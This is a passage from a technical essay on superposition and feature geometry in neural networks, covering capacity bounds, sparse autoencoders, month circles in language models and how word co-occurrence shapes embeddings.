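*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the geometry. Its example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an opposite pair along the remaining axis. The paper studies the matrix F = WWᵀ, which gives the features' total squared length along each direction of the activation space. F stretches every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vector along the axis by 2, so the plane and the axis are its eigenspaces, with eigenvalues 3/2 and 2. Since all the feature vectors have length 1, each feature's share of a dimension is the inverse of its eigenvalue, which is 2/3 for the features in the triangle and 1/2 for those in the pair.

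A feature direction could lie partly in one eigenspace and partly in another. Its share would then be ‖wᵢ‖² divided by a weighted average of the eigenvalues, where each weight is the fraction of the direction's squared length that lies in that eigenspace. This share is at most ‖wᵢ‖² times the average of the inverse eigenvalues, with the same weights, because the inverse of an average is never greater than the average of the inverses. For example, a direction of length 1 split evenly between eigenspaces with eigenvalues 3/2 and 2 would have a share of 1/1.75, or 0.571, just under its limit of 0.583.

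The features' limits add up to m. If their shares also add up to m, every feature must be at its limit, which is possible only if each one lies entirely within a single eigenspace. Ivanov and colleagues also prove that the features in each eigenspace then form a tight frame, meaning they spread their squared length evenly over all directions in that eigenspace. Pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms are all tight frames.

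Ivanov and colleagues verified full use of the dimensions only in toy networks. Across 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the shares added up to approximately m. The fit was slightly looser for very sparse features, some of which spread over several eigenspaces. The proof assumes full use of the dimensions and does not explain why training leads to it. A tight frame determines the shape only when there is one more feature than there are dimensions, as in the pair, triangle and tetrahedron.

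### When a wider network has room for everything

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied the same autoencoder at a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. Although the features were statistically identical, narrow networks gave some of them long vectors and the rest vectors of almost zero length. As the width increased, more features got long vectors, until the network represented all of them.

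The explanation is a trade-off like the one between two features in one dimension. Dropping a feature adds roughly its variance to the error, whatever the width. Including it adds error from interference, which grows with the number of active features k and shrinks as the width m increases. The two errors become comparable when m is around k log(d/k), up to a constant factor, where d is the total number of features. For 50 active features out of 10,000, k log(d/k) is about 265. Compressed sensing has a threshold of the same form.

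Guo and colleagues describe this as a continuous transition, because the fraction of represented features rises smoothly to one. Even the narrow networks used superposition, since they always represented more features than they had dimensions. When some features were more frequent than others, the network represented the frequent ones first and gave them more room, so it needed a greater width to represent everything. The theory predicts the trained networks' behaviour well without requiring polytopes, by treating the overlaps between stored features as if their directions were random.

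### What the toy takes for granted

The experimenters designed the toy network's features to be known, independent and sparse. The data contain nothing but these features, which are combined in h as a weighted sum, and the network is trained to reconstruct each one. A language model is trained to predict text, so its training does not reward preserving a feature that doesn't help with prediction. Its features also need not be independent or correspond to single directions.

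The experiment shows that ordinary training produces superposition when superposition lowers the loss, but it can't show that a language model's features meet the conditions for this. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure about the geometry of the features and the jumps during training.

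### Mixture-of-experts models

Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than ordinary, "dense" models. In a dense layer, every neuron takes part in every computation even though most features are absent, and superposition uses the capacity that would otherwise be idle. A mixture-of-experts layer divides its neurons into blocks called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each input. Skipping the other experts saves computation, so the model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, which they expected to reduce the need for superposition.

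Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea on toy autoencoders with 100 features. The dense network had 20 dimensions. The mixture-of-experts networks divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, with 1, 2 or 5 active at a time. The dense network stored the most features per dimension. In the others, this ratio fell towards one as the number of experts rose.

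Part of that fall may come from the measure, which averages over the experts and then divides by the number of active ones. That number increases from 1 to 5 across the three models. If the weights in the average already add up to one, as one of the paper's descriptions implies, the division alone lowers the result. The comparison between the dense network and the one with four experts does not have this problem, because only one expert is active there.

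The mixture-of-experts models had a higher loss than the dense network at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that such models may become more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". Some superposition also remained. In a separate experiment with ten experts per model and standard random starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts had no feature to themselves.

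These results point in the predicted direction, but the main comparison differs slightly from the one Elhage and colleagues made. They compared networks that do the same amount of computation, whereas the networks here had the same total number of parameters, which left the mixture-of-experts models with fewer active dimensions on each input. Chaudhari and colleagues did match the active dimensions in a second set of experiments, with two or three features. The experts again tended to show less superposition, with more gradual changes in place of the dense networks' sharp boundaries. All of these experiments used synthetic data, and the researchers are uncertain whether the results transfer to full-scale models.

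### A forecasting model that may not need superposition

The toy model also implies that superposition should be absent where a network has enough dimensions for all the features it needs. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) looked for such a case in PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series such as weather and electricity use. Very simple linear models do about as well as PatchTST on the standard benchmarks, which suggests that these forecasts require few features. Yıldırım trained a single-layer version and examined its feed-forward activations, which numbered between 32 and 256 depending on the dataset.

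The test used sparse autoencoders with half, one and four times as many latents as the layer has neurons. If the layer held many superposed features, the largest autoencoder should recover more of them than the smallest, and its reconstructions should produce clearly better forecasts. The average difference in forecast error was only 0.214 per cent. Multiplying the activation of each of the ten most active latents by five also had little effect on the forecasts. Yıldırım concludes that competitive forecasting on these benchmarks does not require superposition, but does not claim that the model contains none.

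Other results in the study are less clear. The larger dictionaries did reconstruct the activations more accurately, in some cases with about half the error. According to the abstract, large parts of them stayed inactive, but in every dataset except one, on road traffic, at most 7 per cent of the largest dictionary's latents were inactive. Yıldırım argues that the extra latents capture structure that makes no difference to the forecasts. That would support a claim about which features the network uses, but not about how many it stores.

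The choice of layer also matters. The feed-forward activations are twice as wide as the vectors that pass between the model's components, and Yıldırım notes that the pressure to share dimensions should be weakest there. The study did not examine the narrower vectors, which have as few as 16 dimensions on some datasets, so features could still overlap in them. Even if they don't, the result fits the standard account, which predicts no superposition where features are few. To count against that account, a study would need to find a network that has more useful, sparse features than dimensions but in which features still don't share dimensions.

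## How many features fit in a layer and can be read back

People use "capacity" for three properties of a layer. One is the number of directions that fit into its m dimensions with little overlap. Another is the number of features whose values a decoder can recover when several are active at once. The third is the number of distinct messages the activation vector can carry, given how precisely the network stores each number. The number of directions is very large even for modest widths, but we can infer little from it about how many features a network can use.

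### Directions that fit

Only m directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues give the standard proof. Choose each entry of each feature direction to be +1/√m or −1/√m by tossing a coin. Every direction then has length 1, and the inner product of any two is an average of m random signs, which tends to be close to zero. The probability that its size exceeds μ is at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2). With d features there are fewer than d²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is below

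d² exp(−mμ²/2).

If this number is 1 or less, some arrangement has no pair with an overlap above μ. This holds for any number of directions d up to exp(mμ²/4), which grows exponentially with the width m. In 4,096 dimensions, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions with overlaps of at most 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with overlaps of at most 0.2.

The same fact follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. Any d points can be mapped into a space whose dimension is proportional to log d while the distances between them hardly change. If the points are the origin and the tips of d perpendicular vectors, the vectors stay nearly perpendicular after the mapping.

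### The overlap that remains

Each overlap can be small, but there is a lower limit on their total. Shi and colleagues derive it from the d × d table of inner products between feature directions of length 1:

- The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to d.
- The directions lie in m dimensions, so at most m eigenvalues differ from zero.
- The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. This total is smallest when m eigenvalues equal d/m each, which gives d²/m.
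- The diagonal contributes d to this total, and the rest comes from overlaps.

Therefore

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

For three features in two dimensions, the squared overlaps must total at least 1.5. The triangle reaches this limit exactly, since each of its six ordered pairs has a squared overlap of 1/4. For d features in m dimensions, dividing the limit by the number of ordered pairs, d(d − 1), gives the lowest possible average squared overlap. The largest overlap must be at least the square root of that average, √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))), which is called the Welch bound. When features far outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to 1/√m however many features there are, or about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

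Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that the same limit holds with separate readout vectors. It then applies to the total squared overlap between readout vectors and feature directions, as long as each readout responds to its own feature with strength 1. Random directions come close to the limit without any training, so closeness alone does not show that training has found an efficient arrangement. In seven random sets, the average squared overlap under the best linear readout was at most 0.05 per cent above the limit.

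Trained models did worse, with an excess of between 0.55 and 20 per cent across 40 released matrices, most of them sparse autoencoder dictionaries. For sparse autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialised model, the excess was at most 0.65 per cent, so it seems to reflect what the model learned. Borobia and colleagues show that the excess measures how unevenly the directions are spread through the space. The latents in these dictionaries may not match the model's features, but the result does not support the idea that models pack their features as evenly as possible.

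### Small overlaps add up

If a feature has an overlap of +0.1 with each of ten fully active features, its readout is 1 even though it is absent. Spacing every pair of directions as far apart as possible doesn't prevent such errors. Three directions in a plane are furthest apart at 120 degrees, but they still cancel when all three features are fully active. If feature values can be any numbers, and some combination of up to 2k directions with nonzero weights adds up to zero, then two different patterns of k active features can produce the same activation vector, and no decoder can tell them apart.

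Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for whether a feature that is either on or off can be read back when up to k features are on at once. The readout takes the inner product of the layer's activations with the feature's own direction wᵢ, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The bias must be low enough that feature i doesn't register when it is off and k others are on. At worst, those others raise its reading by the sum of its k largest positive overlaps, meaning inner products with other features' directions. The bias must also be high enough that feature i registers when it is on and k − 1 others lower its reading, at worst by the summed sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. A suitable bias exists exactly when these two sums add up to less than ‖wᵢ‖².

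One example has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with an overlap of +1/7 or −1/7 between every two directions. With k active features, the test requires k/7 + (k − 1)/7 < 1, so the layer can handle any three active features. For equally spaced arrangements like this one with many more features than dimensions, the limit is about √m/2 active features in m dimensions, or 32 in 4,096 dimensions.

Feature directions don't have to be well spaced for the features to be readable, either. Garg and colleagues add the same long vector to every feature direction, which makes all the directions nearly parallel. The features remain readable because the readout vectors are nearly perpendicular to the added vector. This only works with long vectors, because if the feature directions and readout vectors all have length close to 1 and the errors are small, the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular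 to each other.

### Reading back every combination

People often take the linear representation hypothesis to cover reading features as well as storing them. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, which concerns only storage, from linear accessibility, which requires each feature to have a fixed readout vector whose inner product with the activation vector is close to the feature's value. They ask how many dimensions a layer needs for both if feature values lie between −1 and 1 and every readout must be within ε of the true value on every input with at most k active features.

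A width of order k² log d is enough to read back d features when at most k are active at once. If all overlaps are below ε/k, the k active features together add less than ε to the readout of any other feature. The coin-toss construction produces directions with overlaps this small once the width m reaches about 4k² ln(d)/ε². For a fixed k, the number of readable features can therefore grow exponentially with the width.

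A width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is also necessary, whatever the directions and readout vectors. The proof has three steps:

- A table with values near 1 on its diagonal and only small values elsewhere must have a high rank, but the table of responses of readouts to features has rank m at most. If m is too small, every group of about d/(4k) features must therefore contain a pair in which one feature's readout responds to the other by more than ε/k.
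- By Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, there must then be a single readout that responds this strongly to at least 2k other features.
- At least k of those responses have the same sign. An input that activates these k features produces an error above ε.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout doesn't change this order of growth when the task is to decide whether each feature is on or off.

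Compressed sensing does much better with a different decoder. The best-known method, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation vector. It recovers every pattern of k active features out of d exactly with a width of order k log(d/k). This requires feature directions that nearly preserve the lengths of all sparse combinations, which suitable random directions do with high probability. A linear readout for one feature picks up every other active feature as noise, whereas basis pursuit estimates all the features together and so can account for their contributions.

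The table gives an example with a million features, of which 100 are active at a time. It uses natural logarithms and ignores constant factors. The last row applies to the weaker requirement discussed in the next part.

| Inputs to recover | Decoder | Width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Linear readouts, sufficient width | k² log d | 138,000 |
| All | Linear readouts, necessary width | (k²/log k) log(d/k) | 20,000 |
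| All | Sparse optimisation, sufficient width | k log(d/k) | 920 |
| Most | Linear readouts, sufficient width | k log d | 1,400 |

Decoding features with sparse optimisation instead of linear readouts cuts the sufficient layer width by a factor of about 150. The number of features a layer can hold therefore depends on how they are read.

The formulas are most useful for showing how the required width grows. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the sufficient width for linear readouts but only about doubles it for sparse optimisation. The numbers in the example are not predictions for any model. With ε = 0.5 and its constant included, the coin-toss construction needs 2.2 million dimensions, which is more than the number of features, so each feature could have its own dimension. The lower bound does not formally cover the example, because its proof requires ε to be greater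 than k^1.5 √5/√d, which is 2.24 here, although no feature value exceeds 1. The version for on/off features relies on a lemma that needs roughly 4k³ features, or four million, which is more than the example has.

The layers whose dictionaries Borobia and colleagues examined have between 576 and 4,096 dimensions, far fewer than 138,000. Language models may still not need anything like basis pursuit. Nobody knows whether a million features with 100 active at once is realistic, and a model doesn't obviously need to handle every combination of 100 features. The next layer also doesn't read out all the features at once, since, as Garg and colleagues point out, it contains only as many linear readouts as it has neurons. These bounds leave out the resources needed to compute new features from the stored ones.

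### Small errors and a low R²

Features can be linearly accessible and still score very low on R², the measure Prieto and colleagues use to define superposition. Shi and colleagues show that if d uncorrelated features with equal variance are stored in m dimensions, the total squared error of any linear decoder is at least (d − m) times the variance of one feature, so the average R² is at most m/d. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that limit is about 0.004, no matter how sparse the features are.

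A rare feature is almost always zero, so it has very little variance. Small errors on the many inputs where it is absent can outweigh that variance, even though each error is well below 1/2 and a simple threshold would remove it. Uncorrelated features that far outnumber the dimensions can therefore be linearly accessible, but they can't all be in linear superposition at a strict tolerance. Reading them all back that accurately requires the non-linearity, as it did for the two features in one dimension.

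### Reading back most inputs

In the example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, the guarantee covers at most three active features, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that the same layer correctly recovers an input with six. The guarantee must hold even when all the overlaps push a readout in the same direction. On most inputs, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculates how much this helps. Fix the k active features and then draw all the feature directions at random. The interference in a readout is a sum of about k inner products, each with a typical size of 1/√m and a random sign, so its typical size is √(k/m) when the features are fully active. In the worst case it would grow in proportion to k. All d readouts stay within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, if

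m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ).

This makes the width proportional to k instead of k². For the million features with 100 active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 give a width of about 15,300 dimensions, compared with 2.2 million for the guarantee that covers every input at the same ε. In simulations with up to 4,096 features, a closely related estimate of the failure rate approached the observed rate as failures became rare.

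Vompa chooses the active features before drawing the directions, whereas a trained model has fixed directions and receives many different inputs. A theorem by Ivanitskiy and colleagues fits that situation better. They assume a fixed set of directions that share the space evenly and have small overlaps, with each feature active independently with the same probability. A linear readout with a bias and a ReLU then identifies the active features with high probability, for an average number of active features up to order m/log d. Their worst-case limit is only of order √m. In the example, their condition also gives about 15,300 dimensions, plus a correction that depends on the largest overlap. Guo and colleagues' toy networks used the same kind of decoder, and the width they needed grew in a similar way.

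All these results assume that the directions of features that occur together are not systematically related. This assumption fits the standard account but not the correlation account, in which interference between features such as "December" and "Christmas" helps instead of cancelling out. Vompa accepts that such interference can help but points out that a model may also have to understand "Christmas in July", where "Christmas" appears without "December".

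A real model could also recover features in several steps. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do iterative sparse decoding, and tests whether iterative decoders recover more from real activations. In CLIP, a model trained on images and text, replacing a sparse autoencoder's one-step encoder with iterative ones raised the share of variance recovered from 70 to about 76 per cent. In the language model Qwen3-4B, every version recovered 99.9 per cent. One iterative method reduced the damage to the model's predictions by more than half, while another increased it when run for more steps. These results are weak evidence about how the models themselves decode features, because each method also learned its own dictionary. Vompa writes that it is unknown how much language models use linear accessibility.

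### What finite precision allows

With unlimited precision, a single number could encode any amount of information in its digits. Real networks have limited precision and some noise. If each coordinate lies between −R and R and a decoder can only distinguish values at least δ apart, the activation vector can carry at most

(1 + 2R/δ)^m

different messages. Naming which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits. If each coordinate has 256 distinguishable values, it carries 8 bits, so any decoder needs at least 184 dimensions for the task.

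Codes close to this limit tend to be fragile. Vompa gives the example of a layer that stores the index numbers of the k active features together with their values. This takes only on the order of k dimensions, but a small error in an index would replace one feature with another. If the layer stores a sum of feature directions instead, a small error changes the recovered values only slightly.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) measures how much text a language model can reproduce from one input vector. The researchers froze a model and trained only the vector until the model generated a given text from it. This worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens (words and word pieces), so one vector can carry a great deal of information. But the whole model served as the decoder, and it can predict part of any ordinary text without the vector, so the study also measures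 how much the vector reduces the model's uncertainty about the text. Neither measure gives the number of features that the next layer can read from an activation vector.

### The unknown numbers

Applying any of these formulas to a trained model requires its width, the total number of features d, and the number active at once, k. Only the width is known for certain. An error in d has little effect because d appears inside a logarithm. In Vompa's formula, increasing d from a million to a billion raises the required width from 15,300 dimensions to 20,800. A tenfold error in k changes the required width tenfold.

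The strength of the features matters even more. The tolerance of 0.5 is enough to tell 0 from 1. To detect a feature with a strength of 0.1 while others are active at full strength, the tolerance must fall to 0.05, which raises the required width a hundredfold.

Sparse autoencoders do not measure k directly, because researchers control how many latents are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that reconstruction error is a poor guide to choosing that number. They generated artificial activation vectors from 50 features, with 11 active on average, and trained an autoencoder that could use only five latents at a time. It mixed correlated features together and reached an error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an autoencoder with the correct directions under the same restriction.

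Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a different signal, the average absolute cosine similarity between the dictionary's directions. In their artificial data, it was lowest when the number of active latents matched the true number of active features. In Gemma-2-2b, a Google language model, the setting it indicated was also the one at which small sets of latents worked best as classifiers. They conclude that most commonly used sparse autoencoders have too few active latents.

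This is a promising way to estimate k, but it doesn't establish its value for a real model. The main artificial tests used fewer features than dimensions and gave them perpendicular directions, so the data contained no superposition. The best number of active latents for a dictionary may also differ from the number of active features in the model, especially if the dictionary misses some features or splits one into several latents.

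A reliable measurement of k would test the standard account. Consider a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million equally strong features whose directions are as good as random. With the same tolerance and failure rate as before, Vompa's formula guarantees correct linear readouts for about 26 active features. With 20 active features, the typical interference is about 0.07, which a threshold can easily filter out. With 1,000, it is about 0.49, so even ordinary interference would reach the threshold between "off" and "on". If researchers found 1,000 equally strong features active in such a layer, the standard account could not explain how the next layer reads them. The model would have to arrange related features so that their interference helps, decode them over several steps, or leave many of them unused.

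## Months in a circle and related features in clusters

In trained language models, the directions of features that occur together are often systematically related, though most of the capacity results assume they are not. Sparse autoencoder latents for related topics tend to point in similar directions, and the representations of the months form a circle in calendar order. The standard account explains neither pattern, because it only requires unrelated features to overlap as little as possible.

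### Finding the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles while looking for features that need more than one dimension. A point on a circle takes two coordinates, but so does any pair of separate features, so they needed a test to tell these cases apart. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it in one of two ways:

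- The two parts are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places named in a text.
- The two parts are never active together. An example is the breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed.

A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducibly multi-dimensional. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a two-dimensional cloud of points comes to meeting them. Their separability index is the lowest mutual information between the cloud's two coordinates under any rotation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other, so the index is zero if some rotation makes them independent. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to any one straight line, meaning within a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. A ring of points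 has a high separability index and a low mixture index, because no rotation makes its coordinates independent and no line passes close to most of its points.

To find candidate features, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An autoencoder could rebuild a two-dimensional feature from two latents, but both would have to be active at once, and training penalises active latents. The autoencoder is therefore likely to learn many latents within the same plane, some pointing in similar directions. They grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results using principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which points vary most.

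In GPT-2, the plots showed rings for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. When the researchers ranked 1,000 groups of latents by the two indices, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. When they combined the indices in another way, the months fell to 105th. The test helps narrow a search, but it doesn't establish which features are multi-dimensional. Engels and colleagues did not know why they had found so few interpretable examples.

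### Calendar arithmetic

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, although it has both circles.

For the intervention, the researchers trained a probe that mapped the activation vector at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They moved this point to another day and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended on the angle. The plane from the sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well as the one from the probe. They concluded that the circles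 are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks.

This conclusion is too strong for at least one model. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" They found a circle at the word "August". The model combines the month and the number in layer 18, at the last word of the prompt, but no circle appears there until layers 22 to 25. In layer 18 the model seems to do ordinary addition:

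- When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation vector from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", which is month 14 if one keeps counting past December. For months, this worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly.
- When they copied from the question about August into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Such transfers produced the expected sum, with or without the extra hundred, in over 60 per cent of cases and never produced a month.

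The two studies are compatible. Moving a point around the circle changes which month later layers read, but this does not show that the model adds by moving around the circle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the calendar order of the months has no evident role in the addition.

### The argument from placement

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the circles to argue that superposition is an incomplete theory. Suppose a sparse autoencoder gave us a perfect list of a layer's features and the inputs that activate them. If the theory were complete, we could build an equivalent layer by giving these features almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions, perhaps adjusted for correlations between the features. The post argues that this copy would contain less information and that a model could do less with it.

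The post's best evidence is the order of the days. The standard account doesn't explain why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, though it allows for seven similar directions. The post also cites maps made with UMAP, a method that flattens many dimensions into two while trying to keep neighbours together. These maps should look random if the positions of features are arbitrary, but they show related features in nested groups. Another piece of evidence is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones that point in similar directions.

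A later comment on the post puts the argument more simply. The size of the overlap between two features reflects how they are related in meaning, but it should mean nothing if features overlap only because there isn't room for them all to be perpendicular.

This argument is incomplete because a lack of room forces some features to overlap but does not determine which ones. A network could learn the overlaps that do the least harm or the most good. Apollo Research left open whether a future theory would supplement or replace superposition, and gave replacement a substantial probability, partly because sparse autoencoders may succeed merely by finding clusters in the data.

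### How interference can help

Prieto and colleagues offer an explanation that still involves superposition. Their experiment is similar to Elhage and colleagues' experiment with a toy network, but it uses data from real text. After removing very common words such as prepositions, they took the 10,000 most frequent remaining words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The features are therefore known, as in the toy network, but they have the correlations of real language.

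The autoencoder has the same design as the toy network, with m dimensions. Before the ReLU, its estimate for word i is

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ,

where the first term comes from the word itself and the sum is interference.

Two words that always appear together can share a single dimension, each with the same weight, 1/√2. When they appear, each word contributes 1/2 to its own estimate and 1/2 to the other's, so both estimates are exactly 1, and half of each comes from interference. If only one word appeared, both estimates would be 1/2, when they should be 1 for the word that is present and 0 for the one that is absent.

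The same thing happens with more words. The best linear autoencoder keeps the m perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest. If the data vary in only m directions, reconstruction is perfect, and the interference on feature i is (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is proportional to the feature's own value, measured from its average. Real text varies in more than m directions, so some harmful interference remains. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of the false positives.

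Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights during training, favours the linear solution. If the network relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each feature it stores needs a direction of length close to 1, so the squared weights add up to about d. In the linear solution, they add up to exactly m. With d = 10,000 words and m = 200 dimensions, the sums are roughly 10,000 and 200. The two solutions may differ in accuracy, but a gap this large means weight decay can push strongly towards shared directions.

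A narrow layer has the same effect. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 artificial features whose correlations follow a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, even the network with a ReLU put all the features on a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs, as Elhage and colleagues had found. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 features can form pairs that don't interfere with one another. With 12 dimensions, the features became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

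The autoencoders trained on WikiText behaved similarly. With 200 dimensions, word directions formed clusters for topics such as sports and proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back. Clusters also appeared among words that the autoencoders reconstructed poorly (R² below 0.3). A network can therefore place a word near related words without storing it well enough to recover it, so a meaningful cluster is not by itself evidence of superposition.

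### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

In WikiText, "January" appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". Principal component analysis of the raw word lists already arranges the months in a circle, and the directions learned by an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions form the same circle. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" point towards the months they occur with. "December" raises the autoencoder's estimate for "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months almost cancel when added together.

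A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular. The months are in linear superposition by Prieto and colleagues' definition. But this score alone doesn't show that the overlap helps. A layer with hundreds of dimensions has plenty of room for twelve overlapping directions, and suitable readout vectors can cancel the interference between them, as with the cat and happy directions.

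Better evidence comes from comparing a word's estimate in real text with its estimate when it is the only word in the input. If interference were only harmful, the estimate would be better for the word alone. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the network recovered almost nothing from the word alone, but reached an R² above 0.5 on real text. Context improved the estimate in 81 per cent of the validation samples that contained "Beatles", and in the same share of those that contained "Christmas". When "Christmas" appeared alone, its estimate was only 0.2, although the correct value was 1. When related words appear without the word itself, the ReLU and its negative bias suppress the false positive, but they also make the network underestimate "Christmas" when it appears in an unusual context.

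Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words each kind of decoder could recover from a network with 800 dimensions, using a threshold of 0.5. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words, more than half the vocabulary, presumably fell short with either decoder. The threshold is also lenient, because a word can pass even if half of its variance is lost.

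These counts suggest that the network still relies heavily on the ReLU to filter out interference. The network has more dimensions than the 522 words that a linear decoder can recover, so those words alone would not need to share dimensions. The number of recovered features exceeds the number of dimensions only when the words that need a non-linear decoder are included. But filtering and helpful interference can both act on the same word, as they do for "Beatles", so helpful interference may also affect many of the 4,073 words.

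### Presence and value

Correlations cannot explain every circle, because networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, also arrange numbers in circles even though every pair of numbers occurs equally often. To account for this, Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of features. A presence-coding feature records whether a discrete property is present, such as whether the word is "cat". A value-coding feature records a number that a linear readout can recover, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle. If a network stores two coordinates for each city, plotting them produces a map whether or not any features are in superposition.

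Their modular addition network receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Each pair appears only once in the training and validation data. Placing the number a at the angle θₐ = 2πka/113, for some whole number k, turns addition into rotation. The sum of a and b lies at the angle θₐ + θᵦ, whose cosine is

cos(θₐ + θᵦ) = cos θₐ cos θᵦ − sin θₐ sin θᵦ.

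A full turn returns to the starting point, so the network doesn't need a separate step to compute the remainder. It therefore benefits from storing sines and cosines, which trace out circles.

Another network receives two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and predicts their relative position, such as "north-west". Subtracting their coordinates gives the answer. Linear probes trained on some of the cities predicted the positions of the others with an average R² of 0.98.

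To test whether the networks use these values, the researchers ran them with only the part of the embeddings that stores the values, and then with only that part removed.

| Part of the embeddings kept | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding part | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding part | 22.4% | 3.1% |

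In both networks, the part that encodes the value takes up less than a tenth of the dimensions. That part alone is nearly enough for the networks to do the task, and they fail without it. Both networks use this geometry, which comes from the task.

### Data or task

This distinction suggests asking whether any striking arrangement of features follows their co-occurrence in the data or whether the task requires it. For the calendar circles in language models, most of the evidence favors co-occurrence. GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do calendar arithmetic, and Llama-3.1-8B can do it without using the circle for the addition.

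Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from word counts. They start from a table that compares how often two words appear near each other with how often they would by chance:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear together and Pᵢ is the frequency of word i. Word embedding models learn vectors whose inner products approximate this table. For the months, the entries depend almost entirely on how far apart two months are, so each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves around the year. The slowest wave has the largest amplitude, so the two leading coordinates of month t are proportional to

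cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12),

which describe a circle. The predicted shapes closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. For example, it derives the circle of fifths in music from the symmetry of how chords occur together.

Checking co-occurrence within a group of features is not enough, because the rest of the vocabulary can produce the same geometry. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the table, the circle (which left out "May") still appeared in the correct order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" carry enough information about the season to restore it. Their theory also predicts maps, since the names of nearby places tend to appear together. A map in a language model may therefore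 come from the data, even though the network that compared cities formed one because its task required it.

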